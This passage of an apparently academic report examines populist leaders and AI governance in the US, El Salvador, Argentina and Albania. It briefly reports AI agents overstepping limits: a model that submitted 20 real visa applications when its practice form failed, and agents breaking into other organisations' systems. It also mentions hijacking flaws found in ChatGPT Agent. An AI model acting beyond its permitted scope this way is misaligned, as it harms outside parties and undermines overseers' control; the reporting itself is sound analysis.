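DOGE combined the appeals to the people and to competence that define technopopulism. The White House spoke of a mandate from voters, and Musk said his team included some of the world's best software engineers. DOGE treated disagreement inside the government mostly as inefficiency, as Andrej Babiš did when he promised to run the Czech state as a firm. The bodies in DOGE's way were ones that mediate between citizens and rulers. They included Congress, which had approved the spending, and a council that represented scholars and the public.

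Buštíková and Guasti's term, technocratic populism, fits even better, because it describes a leader who uses experts and discards them when they become a burden. IBTimes UK says Musk left because he had used up the days he was allowed to serve, but NewsOne adds that he had regularly clashed with the administration. Either way, DOGE soon became less active without him, and Trump kept the power to cut programmes.

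The comparison is weakest on DOGE's expertise, because Fox and Cavanaugh, unlike Caramani's technocrats, could not claim superior knowledge. They understood the humanities less well than the people they overruled, and they relied on ChatGPT and the president's support. Salvaggio anticipated this in February 2025, when he wrote that AI did not have to make good decisions, only to look like a plausible competitor to human officials for long enough to remove them. He also predicted that automated agencies would then cause a national crisis, but nothing in DOGE's known record goes that far.

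Technocratic populists have usually needed real specialists, who had reputations to protect and could resign in public. A leader who can present an AI system's answer as expert judgment avoids the risk of a public resignation, though a court or journalist may still ask to see the prompt.

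## El Salvador and who gains control when a president buys AI services

Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, has used AI to expand what his government offers, whereas DOGE mostly used it to choose what the American government should stop doing. Since 2023 he has made agreements with Google and with Elon Musk's company xAI to bring AI into hospitals and schools. In 2025 he founded a national AI agency. This agency is unusual evidence of what a populist does when he can write the rules himself, because most populists who attacked regulators had inherited them from earlier governments.

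The agreements also raise the possibility that the companies, and not the president, will end up in control.

### A president with few rivals

Bukele took office in 2019 after campaigning against the two parties that had governed since the civil war, calling them "the same ones as always". He is a populist under Mudde's definition because he claims to speak for an honest people against a corrupt political class. His rule is also personalist, since he founded his own party, New Ideas. He has called himself the "CEO of El Salvador", much as Andrej Babiš promised to run the Czech state like a firm.

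According to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools*, Bukele is popular because violence fell during his "war" on gangs, but human rights groups say thousands of innocent people are in prison.

In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its new majority in the legislature to dismiss all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Their replacements soon ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. He won the 2024 election with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

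According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a law that El Salvador's legislature passed with little debate in May 2025 lets the government monitor, punish and dissolve organisations it labels "foreign agents". Local groups with foreign funding therefore take a risk if they dispute the government's claims about AI.

### The Bitcoin precedent

Bukele's earlier technology project was Bitcoin. In June 2021 he told a conference in Miami that El Salvador would make it legal tender, and the legislature passed the law within a week. The government offered $30 to anyone who downloaded its payment app, Chivo, but many people spent the money and stopped using the app. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that some businesspeople, journalists and activists complained that Chivo was using their personal data without permission.

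In 2025, under pressure from the IMF, El Salvador's legislature made accepting Bitcoin voluntary. In the opinion article *El Salvador Embarks on a Perilous A.I. Experiment*, Valencia describes the change as ending Bitcoin's status as legal tender and blames the project's failure partly on low public adoption.

No institution inside the country had stopped the Bitcoin project, but a foreign lender forced the president to retreat. Lenders support his AI projects, however. The World Bank is paying for much of the school reform, and CAF, a Latin American development bank, supports the health programme. AI services may also be harder to avoid than Bitcoin, which Salvadorans could ignore by continuing to use dollars, because a patient can't so easily ignore an app if the nearest clinic has lost its doctor.

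### Google and a doctor in an app

Google and El Salvador's government announced a seven-year partnership in August 2023. Google Cloud's *Google plans to establish operations in El Salvador* (2023) describes plans to put public services such as permits and electronic invoices on Google's systems. The agreement also covers health and education. Google opened an office in San Salvador in April 2024.

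Most of the money in the agreement goes from El Salvador to Google, although Salvadoran officials presented it as an investment by the company. Nearshore Americas found that the law behind the agreement guarantees "at least US$ 500 million" of public money for agencies that want to buy Google's services. El Salvador Now (2023) cites an economist who contrasted this with Costa Rica, where the chipmaker Intel was investing $1.2 billion of its own money.

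The government classified the contract as confidential for seven years, the planned length of the partnership. This weakens the argument that Bukele's election victories justify his control of the programme, because voters can't judge an agreement without knowing its price or what Google may do with public records.

The best-known result is DoctorSV, a free telemedicine app built on Google's Gemini model, which Bukele announced in November 2025. In its second phase, from April 2026, patients answer a questionnaire and an AI assistant looks for signs of chronic disease. The assistant can order laboratory tests without an in-person appointment. It then suggests a classification of the results to a doctor, who treats the patient through the app. The assistant also sends reminders and schedules calls so that patients keep to their treatment.

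Bukele presented this phase on television with four specialists around him, including a Google executive, a physician and a manager from CAF. The scene fits Guasti and Buštíková's description of technocratic populism.

The government has a reasonable case for the app. It says DoctorSV could handle up to 30,000 consultations a day, and people who live far from a hospital would save a long journey. Iván Solano, president of the country's medical college, accepts that the app may be an immediate solution for some patients. He objects that it gets preference over other services for money and supplies, and that it is paid for with a loan. Rafael Aguirre, a doctors' union leader, warns that doctors may miss complications when they don't see patients face to face.

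Global Voices also reports that more than 7,700 public health workers lost their jobs in 2025. Valencia links the cuts to austerity, and they do not prove that AI replaced the workers. But they matter when judging an app's benefits, because consultations that would widen access in a working health service may only partly make up for missing staff in a shrinking one.

Much of the praise for DoctorSV comes from organisations that helped build or finance it. An article in The Lancet, a medical journal, also called the programme a model that countries with few resources could copy. To find out whether it is safe, researchers would have to compare its patients with similar patients at clinics and count the illnesses missed in each group, because the number of consultations doesn't measure safety.

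### Tutors in a thousand schools

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its Grok model to more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools within two years and use it to tutor over a million pupils. Bukele called the country a "testbed for innovation". Newsday pointed out that xAI had earlier that year removed posts in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler.

The schools already had a smaller programme. According to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*, it began in ten schools in 2024 and had reached about 1,000 by autumn 2026. That is roughly a fifth of the schools in xAI's plan. In September 2026 Bukele promised to reach the rest within 18 months. That deadline, about March 2028, is some three months later than the original announcement implied. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar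 el aprendizaje* (2026) puts the reform's goal at about 500,000 pupils, half of xAI's figure.

It is unclear how many of these schools use Grok. Musk wrote in August 2026 that Grok was providing education in El Salvador, but the pilot started before his company's agreement.

Bukele's main evidence of success is a June 2026 test at the 171 schools then in the pilot. The test, PISA for Schools, is a version of the international PISA exam that lets schools compare themselves with other countries. He said the pupils' scores were about the same as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. According to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), the result covered 1,198 pupils, or about seven per school.

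If the programme caused this, the gain would be enormous. In 2022 Salvadoran pupils scored an average of 343 points in mathematics, against 475 in Germany. By a common rule of thumb, 20 points equal about a year of schooling, so the pupils would have made up more than six years in little more than one. It seems more likely that many of them were already ahead of the national average at the start. To find out, researchers would need the same pupils' earlier results, or results from similar schools without tutors.

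AI was also only one part of the reform. Teachers received training, and their attendance rose from 76 to 97 percent, according to San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola*. If pupils lose a lesson whenever a teacher is absent, they received about 28 percent more teaching, which might have raised their marks without any software. The government says that the AI tutors support teachers rather than replace them, and the better attendance is consistent with that.

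PISA for Schools is an outside test, which makes this better evidence than a ministry's own exam. But the World Bank, which publicised the result, has a stake in the reform. In March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to modernise public schools from grades 2 to 11, for which Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) gives a figure of $501 million. The Bank did warn that the result does not apply to the whole school system. National PISA tests in 2029 should give a better measure of the expansion, though they won't separate the tutors' effect from that of the rest of the reform.

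### An AI agency that can refuse very little

In February 2025, at Bukele's request, the legislature passed the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), which created the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA, from its Spanish initials). *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, a note by the law firm García & Bodán on the original version, describes the agency as attached to the presidency. In July 2025, the legislature amended the law to give ANIA its own legal identity and "administrative, budgetary, functional and technical" autonomy.

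The president kept control over the agency's leadership after the change. He appoints its executive director for five years, with one possible renewal, and picks the deputy. The agency has no board, and the legislature does not confirm either appointment. He can dismiss the director only for listed causes, such as a serious and proven failure of duty, and must first grant a hearing. This resembles the protection that American trade commissioners had until 2026. But the president decides whether such a failure occurred, and a director who challenged a dismissal in court would face a judiciary whose top judges Bukele's party had replaced.

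The director also sends the agency's budget to the presidency before it goes to the legislature. ANIA may accept donations directly from private parties, and the article that allows this does not exclude AI companies. Its first director, Mario Flamenco, is a leading figure in the Bitcoin community, according to Bit2Me News, the news site of a cryptocurrency exchange.

In August 2025 Flamenco signed the agency's detailed rules, ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025). They give it far less power than proposals for an AGI authority usually include:

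| Power | What ANIA has |
|---|---|
| Licensing | A register. Operators must join if AI is the main factor in certain decisions, such as diagnosis, credit or school admission. Companies that only supply general-purpose models need not. |
| Inspection | Document checks, remote audits and visits, normally with notice, to confirm that safeguards exist |
| Access to models | No right to demand source code, architecture, weights or raw training data |
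| Control of computing power | None, and systems still in training need not register |
| Incident reports | Operators must have procedures for handling incidents, but no duty to report them to ANIA |

The director can refuse to register a company. Under the law, registration protects developers from liability when other people misuse their tools, provided they have made reasonable efforts to meet the standards. A company that is refused registration can still train and release models.

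When an operator breaks the rules, ANIA normally starts with advice and allows at least 60 days to fix the problem. It then sends a formal notice and offers technical help before issuing an order. Only serious and repeated violations go to other authorities. ANIA can act faster against a clear and imminent danger, though the rules don't specify what it may do.

The rules also cover public bodies that use AI. If DoctorSV made diagnoses or a tutor graded pupils on a large scale, the public body in charge would have to register, but Google and xAI would not have to register merely for supplying the AI. A director appointed by Bukele would then have to check a programme that Bukele had promoted on television. The agency that supervises data protection has a similar problem, because the president also appoints its head, for a renewable three-year term (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

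ANIA does not fit neatly into the debate over whether populists abolish or capture expert bodies, because its mandate was to promote AI from the beginning and nobody had to divert it. A leader who writes an agency's statute can make the agency serve him without breaking any rule.

The weak powers have a more innocent explanation. El Salvador trains none of the world's leading models, and a small country that demanded strict licences might drive companies away. Stacy Herbert, who runs El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office, advertises the country as "the World's AI Sandbox" while others build "regulatory walls". A non-populist government might have made the same choice. The appointment rules are harder to explain this way, since investors often prefer regulators that a president can't control.

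### Are the companies the captors?

So far, this report has described leaders who capture agencies, sometimes with help from friendly companies. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato gives the companies a larger role. A few of them control the chips, data and models that advanced AI needs. Once hospitals and schools depend on AI systems, a company's decisions about price, access and design begin to work like public rules. Populists dislike regulators and courts for slowing a leader down, and large technology companies may dislike them for slowing expansion. Both therefore gain when oversight weakens, even if they never coordinated.

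Valencia makes a similar argument about El Salvador. He thinks AI companies value the country for its data and its willingness to let them experiment on people. He borrows the term "data colonialism" from the scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who compare extracting data to the way earlier empires extracted land and minerals.

The agreements on data give this view some support. DoctorSV connects hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies through Google's services, so sensitive records pass through a private company's systems. Because the contract is secret, outsiders can't tell whether Google may use the records for anything else. In its announcement, xAI said its project would generate new datasets but did not say who would own them. Under the AI law, partners in a joint project settle ownership by contract.

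xAI will also help to write rules. The Spanish announcement, which Dinero published, promises that the company and the government will together create "regulatory guidelines", along with frameworks for audit and safety. This is close to a textbook sign of industry capture.

It is harder to say who could end the agreements, because the terms for cancelling Google's contract are secret, like the rest of it. Bukele's party could presumably vote to stop the funding, but the government would then have to move years of records and retrain staff while patients waited. Google would lose very little, since $500 million over seven years is about $71 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of its cloud revenue in 2024.

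The schools may be easier to move to another supplier, because an AI tutor is more replaceable than a national system of medical records. The government's bargaining power also depends on the price. The cost of the xAI agreement is unknown, according to the news agency EFE in Infobae's *Presidente salvadoreño destaca evaluación de plan piloto con IA en escuelas públicas* (2026). Jen Kha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that the schools get Grok free, according to Infobae's *Bukele promete “noticias fantásticas” sobre la educación en El Salvador* (2026). If she is right, the government saves money but can't threaten to withhold payment when it is unhappy with the service.

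Still, Bukele controlled the legislature and had replaced the constitutional judges before Google signed anything, so the companies did not give him his power. He also uses rival suppliers for health and education, which limits his dependence on either. He benefits from the companies' prestige, while xAI gets a national showcase and ends its announcement by inviting other governments to get in touch.

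A disagreement between the government and xAI would show more clearly which of them was in charge, though parents would have little say. Suppose Bukele wanted the tutor to teach a flattering history of his war on gangs. xAI could refuse, but it would risk losing the showcase project. Now suppose a change xAI made to Grok altered its answers about politics. Teachers might notice only after thousands of lessons, and ANIA could not demand the weights or training data to find out why.

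The strongest evidence for the companies' influence is that Bukele's agency has almost none of the powers that would make an AGI authority worth capturing. He probably gave them up because he could not have used them. If El Salvador demanded to inspect Grok's weights, xAI would probably leave rather than agree. A president of the United States would have much more to gain from an authority with strong powers, because the leading companies have their offices, staff and many of their data centres in his country.

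For now, the arrangement in El Salvador looks more like a bargain than control by either side. Bukele gets services and prestige, and the companies get customers, data and light regulation. The companies may gain more power as hospitals and schools come to depend on them. People outside the bargain, such as doctors' unions and the opposition, can object but have little power to change it.

### Argentina and Albania

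Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is a populist who attacks a political "caste" in the name of ordinary citizens, although he wants a much smaller state than Bukele does. In July 2024 his security ministry created an AI policing unit by resolution, without a vote in Congress. Its tasks include monitoring public social media, recognising faces in camera footage and using old crime data to predict new crimes. Human rights groups warned that people would censor themselves if they thought the police were reading their posts. The unit shows that a leader who wants to shrink the state may make an exception for AI that strengthens the police. It doesn't show how Milei would treat an AGI authority, because the unit uses AI and does not regulate it.

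In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Rama leads an established party and favours joining the European Union, so he is not clearly a populist. His promise was closer to technocracy, since he proposed to replace officials who take bribes with a machine that could not take them. The decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so he kept the legal power. The state's information technology agency had developed the system with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders.

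## What the second Trump administration has done with federal AI bodies

Unlike Nayib Bukele, who founded his own AI agency, Donald Trump inherited one. Since January 2025 his government has renamed the agency but kept it, given an intelligence agency the lead role in some of the most sensitive testing, and created a task force that reports directly to the White House. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, these actions are the closest thing to a test of how a populist would treat an AGI authority.

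The test is seriously limited because no law gave these bodies fixed terms, restrictions on dismissal or a secure budget, so Trump could close or redirect them as he liked. His choices show what he preferred, but not whether strong legal protections would have stopped him.

### The institute that lost "safety" from its name

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in Britain. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department that develops technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its job was to develop ways to test advanced models for dangers and to write voluntary guidance. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million.

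The institute could not require companies to show it their models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, its staff and their British counterparts jointly tested a new model from each company.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes this as eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, left in February 2025. News organisations reported that month that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which would have badly damaged such a young institute. NIST dismissed fewer people than planned, and it is unclear how many of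 the institute's staff left.

The administration then changed the institute's mandate. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement, in which it removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems for hidden dangers, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

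The centre's daily work changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the centre's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a working day.

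Later that month the centre published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that the Chinese models performed worse and were much easier to hijack, and Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be correct, but the centre's staff work for a secretary who wants American models to win, so they would have found it harder to publish the opposite result.

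None of the four fates fully describes what happened to the institute. Trump did not abolish it, and hollowing out describes only his first few months, because the centre kept its access to models and went on testing them. Industry capture is hard to establish because the agency has no rules to relax or licences to grant. Political capture comes closest, since the government kept the body and gave it new purposes, but the institute had very little legal mandate to be diverted from. Lutnick also announced the new purposes in public, and the known test results do not suggest that the centre treated friendly companies more gently. Mostly, an elected government openly redirected the institute, though the DeepSeek report may be a sign of something more political.

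### Britain did it first

Populism may have had little to do with the new name. On 14 February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick's announcement, Britain's Labour government, which few political scientists would call populist, dropped the same word when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also narrowed the institute's subject in much the same way. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

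But Britain is not a fully independent comparison. Three days earlier it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and it wanted good relations with Trump and with American AI companies. Kyle may have been adapting to the new American government before it had decided what to do with its own institute.

The two governments differed more in how they treated the institutes they had inherited. Kyle said his institute's work would not change, and he added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. Lutnick presented his change as a break with censorship, so his attack on the old institute is better evidence of populism than the new name.

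### Secret tests at the NSA

Trump returned to AI testing in June 2026, with an order he had postponed the month before. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

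The order does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the order, officials are to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the NSA's director makes the most important decision. This looks like a mild case of bypassing, one of Andrés Mejía Acosta's terms for attacks on state agencies. It makes practical sense because the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small civilian centre could. But outside scientists cannot check a secret threshold, and would not notice if the director applied it more strictly to one company than to another.

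The same section of the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, which would be the central power of most proposed AGI authorities.

### "Police yourselves"

Calls for stricter rules grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Trump resisted these calls, and Axios reported in mid-September that he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Caramani found in both populism and technocracy the idea that a ruler who knows the general interest needs no other body to check him, and Trump's remark is an unusually blunt version of it. The remark was also a boast, and his actions over the next three weeks were more conventional.

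On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

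- Technical controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor who suits it.

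The promises have become a little more definite since officials met the six companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder.

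On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order changes little in law. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

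The name matters more as a sign of how Trump deals with regulators. In late November he announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory". According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal procedure and a cost study, and might violate companies' freedom of speech. Congress set up the SEC as an independent commission, yet Trump announced the plan himself on social media, while criticising a television host for saying "AI".

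### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials who keep their other jobs, on 4 October 2026. In his announcement, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that it would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

| Person | Other post | Role in the Force |
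|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; joint head of a group on carrying out the Accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair; law enforcement and responsibility |
| Emil Michael | Head of research and engineering at the Pentagon | Vice chair; incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Vice chair; critical infrastructure |
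| JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent | Vice president, defence secretary, treasury secretary | Members |
| David Sacks, Condoleezza Rice | Former AI adviser to Trump, former secretary of state | Outside participants; Sacks leads a study of AI risks |

The membership given here comes from press accounts of the Force's charter and first meeting, including Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Bessent. The commerce secretary, whose department contains the renamed institute, is not one of the four leaders.

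Under its charter, the Force is to examine threats to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological risks. It should also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Its final report will cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

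The Force has 120 days to finish. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, it would be 1 February. According to a White House account of the meeting, described in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the Force itself was established for 120 days, so it may be temporary, like DOGE.

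Its first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the problem itself.

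The Force replied that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Michael in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but Clayton soon said it was considering mandatory reports. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says of companies whose AI systems hack a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

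### The investigator on the task force

The Force cannot fine a company or take it to court, but its leaders warned AI developers in October that they would not tolerate late reports or "a failure to take responsibility". Clayton said on television that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC, also leads the Force's law enforcement work.

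On 30 September, the day after the Accord, an official at Ferguson's agency, the FTC, confirmed to Reuters that it had opened an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. If so, at least two of the six companies were already under investigation by the president's appointee when they made their voluntary promises to the president.

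An FTC inquiry puts pressure on a company long before any trial. The agency can demand internal documents, and a settlement often places the company under a 20-year order. If the Force suggests that a company hire a particular auditor, the company is free to refuse, but its lawyers know that one of the officials making the suggestion can also recommend a lawsuit. They will probably advise the company to agree, even if nobody mentions the inquiry.

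Ferguson's two jobs could also damage the reporting system that Michael is designing. A company whose AI agent has broken into a hospital's network should tell the government at once, but it has a reason to disclose as little as possible if Ferguson can read the report. In the 1970s, American pilots similarly hesitated to report their mistakes to a regulator that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which has no such power. The Force could likewise withhold incident reports from the FTC's investigators unless a company had tried to hide something.

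One innocent explanation for Ferguson's seat is that the FTC is the main federal agency for consumer protection, so a task force on AI would look incomplete without it. The heads of independent agencies have also long sat on such groups. Ronald Reagan, for example, created a working group on financial markets in 1988 that includes the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the SEC. Clayton belonged to it when he ran the SEC.

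Those chairs had more freedom to disagree with the president than Ferguson has. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump can fire him for refusing an instruction about a single company, and the FTC no longer has a Democratic member to publish a dissent.

In November the Justice Department also announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is its main point of contact with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, says the department's task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways, but it also gives political appointees an early opportunity to protect a friend.

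There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either agency. Outsiders could look for unequal treatment by comparing the FTC's demands on OpenAI and Anthropic with its demands on xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, ran DOGE for Trump. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so that comparison may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement.

### Is there anything to capture?

The case for calling all this political capture rests mostly on who answers to whom. The Force reports only to the White House, and Trump can replace its leaders at any time. He also speaks for the SEC before it has acted. But the case lacks a decision that rewards a friendly company or punishes a hostile one. The companies under investigation include two that signed Trump's Accord. Clayton responded to the visa applications by telling Anthropic to help repair the systems its model had affected, which a government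 of any kind might have done.

Ordinary coordination explains most of the Force's first two months, in which it formed committees, ordered a study and asked for incident reports. People who accept this may still object that Congress has played little part. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Several influential Republican senators did not know about the plans before the announcement, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a report by Politico. Trump promised that the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but his officials will choose whom to meet. The president is going around mediating bodies without taking over an expert agency, which fits the theory of technopopulism better than it fits capture.

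The evidence of industry influence is stronger. Kupor was a managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Sacks is also a venture capitalist. The June order gave the government a third of the access time that earlier drafts had proposed. This suited developers, but it does not prove that they asked for it. The government also buys from the companies it is supposed to watch. America.gov, a website that Trump launched on the day of the Accord to answer questions about federal services, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

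Clayton may let the industry write its own standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that he could permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have one, supervised by the SEC, that can fine or expel its members. It works partly because the law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar law, an AI organisation would have trouble disciplining large companies, because they could leave.

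However, the companies probably do not have full control, since they are unlikely to have arranged an FTC inquiry or a debate about mandatory reports. Industry influence and presidential pressure can also exist together, because a company may welcome the absence of licences and still fear the president's investigators.

The best explanation for the lack of clear capture is that most of these bodies have few powers worth capturing. The renamed institute cannot block a model's release, and neither the Accord nor the Force gives officials a right to enter a data centre. Trump had little to gain from corrupting them and little reason to close them. He has said he wants to stay ahead of China and protect economic growth, and weak AI bodies hinder neither goal. The FTC and the Justice Department, by contrast, can impose large costs on a company under laws that are not about AI. A president who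 wanted to punish or protect an AI developer would find them far more useful than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Force's report could change this if it recommends a law requiring companies to disclose incidents. Such a law would give officials the kind of secret incident data that would make an AGI authority worth controlling. Congress could decide who receives the incident reports and require officials to share them with members of both parties. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years. Those majorities may therefore want access to the incident reports, but Trump could veto any disclosure law.

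## What voters want from experts and AI in government

A leader who took over an AGI authority would still have to win elections, at least while they remained fair. In the model of his choice between capture and closure, the more voters approved of either step, the less it would hurt him politically. Surveys give some idea of how voters might react. They also help test the theory that populists and technocrats share an opponent in party politics, by showing whether ordinary citizens dislike it for similar reasons.

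### Populists who want experts

Before Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the justice secretary, Michael Gove, said people in the country had had enough of experts. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, tested this idea with a survey in nine European democracies.

They treated technocratic attitudes as a combination of three beliefs. Elitism is the belief that people with superior knowledge and ability should guide society on behalf of those who lack them. Expertise is the belief that science and skill can find the best answer to a public problem. Anti-politics is the belief that politicians are incompetent or corrupt, that elections make them think only of the short term, and that party conflict harms the common good. Someone who trusts scientists but also values parliamentary debate would not count as technocratic.

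Bertsou and Caramani then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. About 12 percent of respondents formed a technocratic group, and the share was larger in southern and eastern Europe, at 13 to 20 percent. Older surveys used a single question about having experts, "not government", make decisions. People who despise their government can agree with that without believing that an elite should rule. Those surveys had suggested far more support for rule by experts. According to LSE (2016), 83 percent of Poles and 84 percent of Romanians were in favour of it in 2015.

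Bertsou repeated the survey in December 2020, during the pandemic, with more than 10,000 people in nine European countries and the United States. *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (University of St. Gallen, 2025) gives the size of each group. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2026) describes the groups' attitudes, using a survey from the same month in an overlapping set of countries.

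| Group | Expertise | Anti-politics | Elitism | Populism | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | High | High | High | Low | 15.2% |
| Populist | High | High | Low | High | 18.1% |
| Party-democratic | Not a defining feature | Low | Not a defining feature | Low | 14.5% |

Just over half of respondents fitted none of these groups, so most voters have no consistent view of who should govern. The share with technocratic views ranged from 11.5 percent in the United States to 21.5 percent in Poland.

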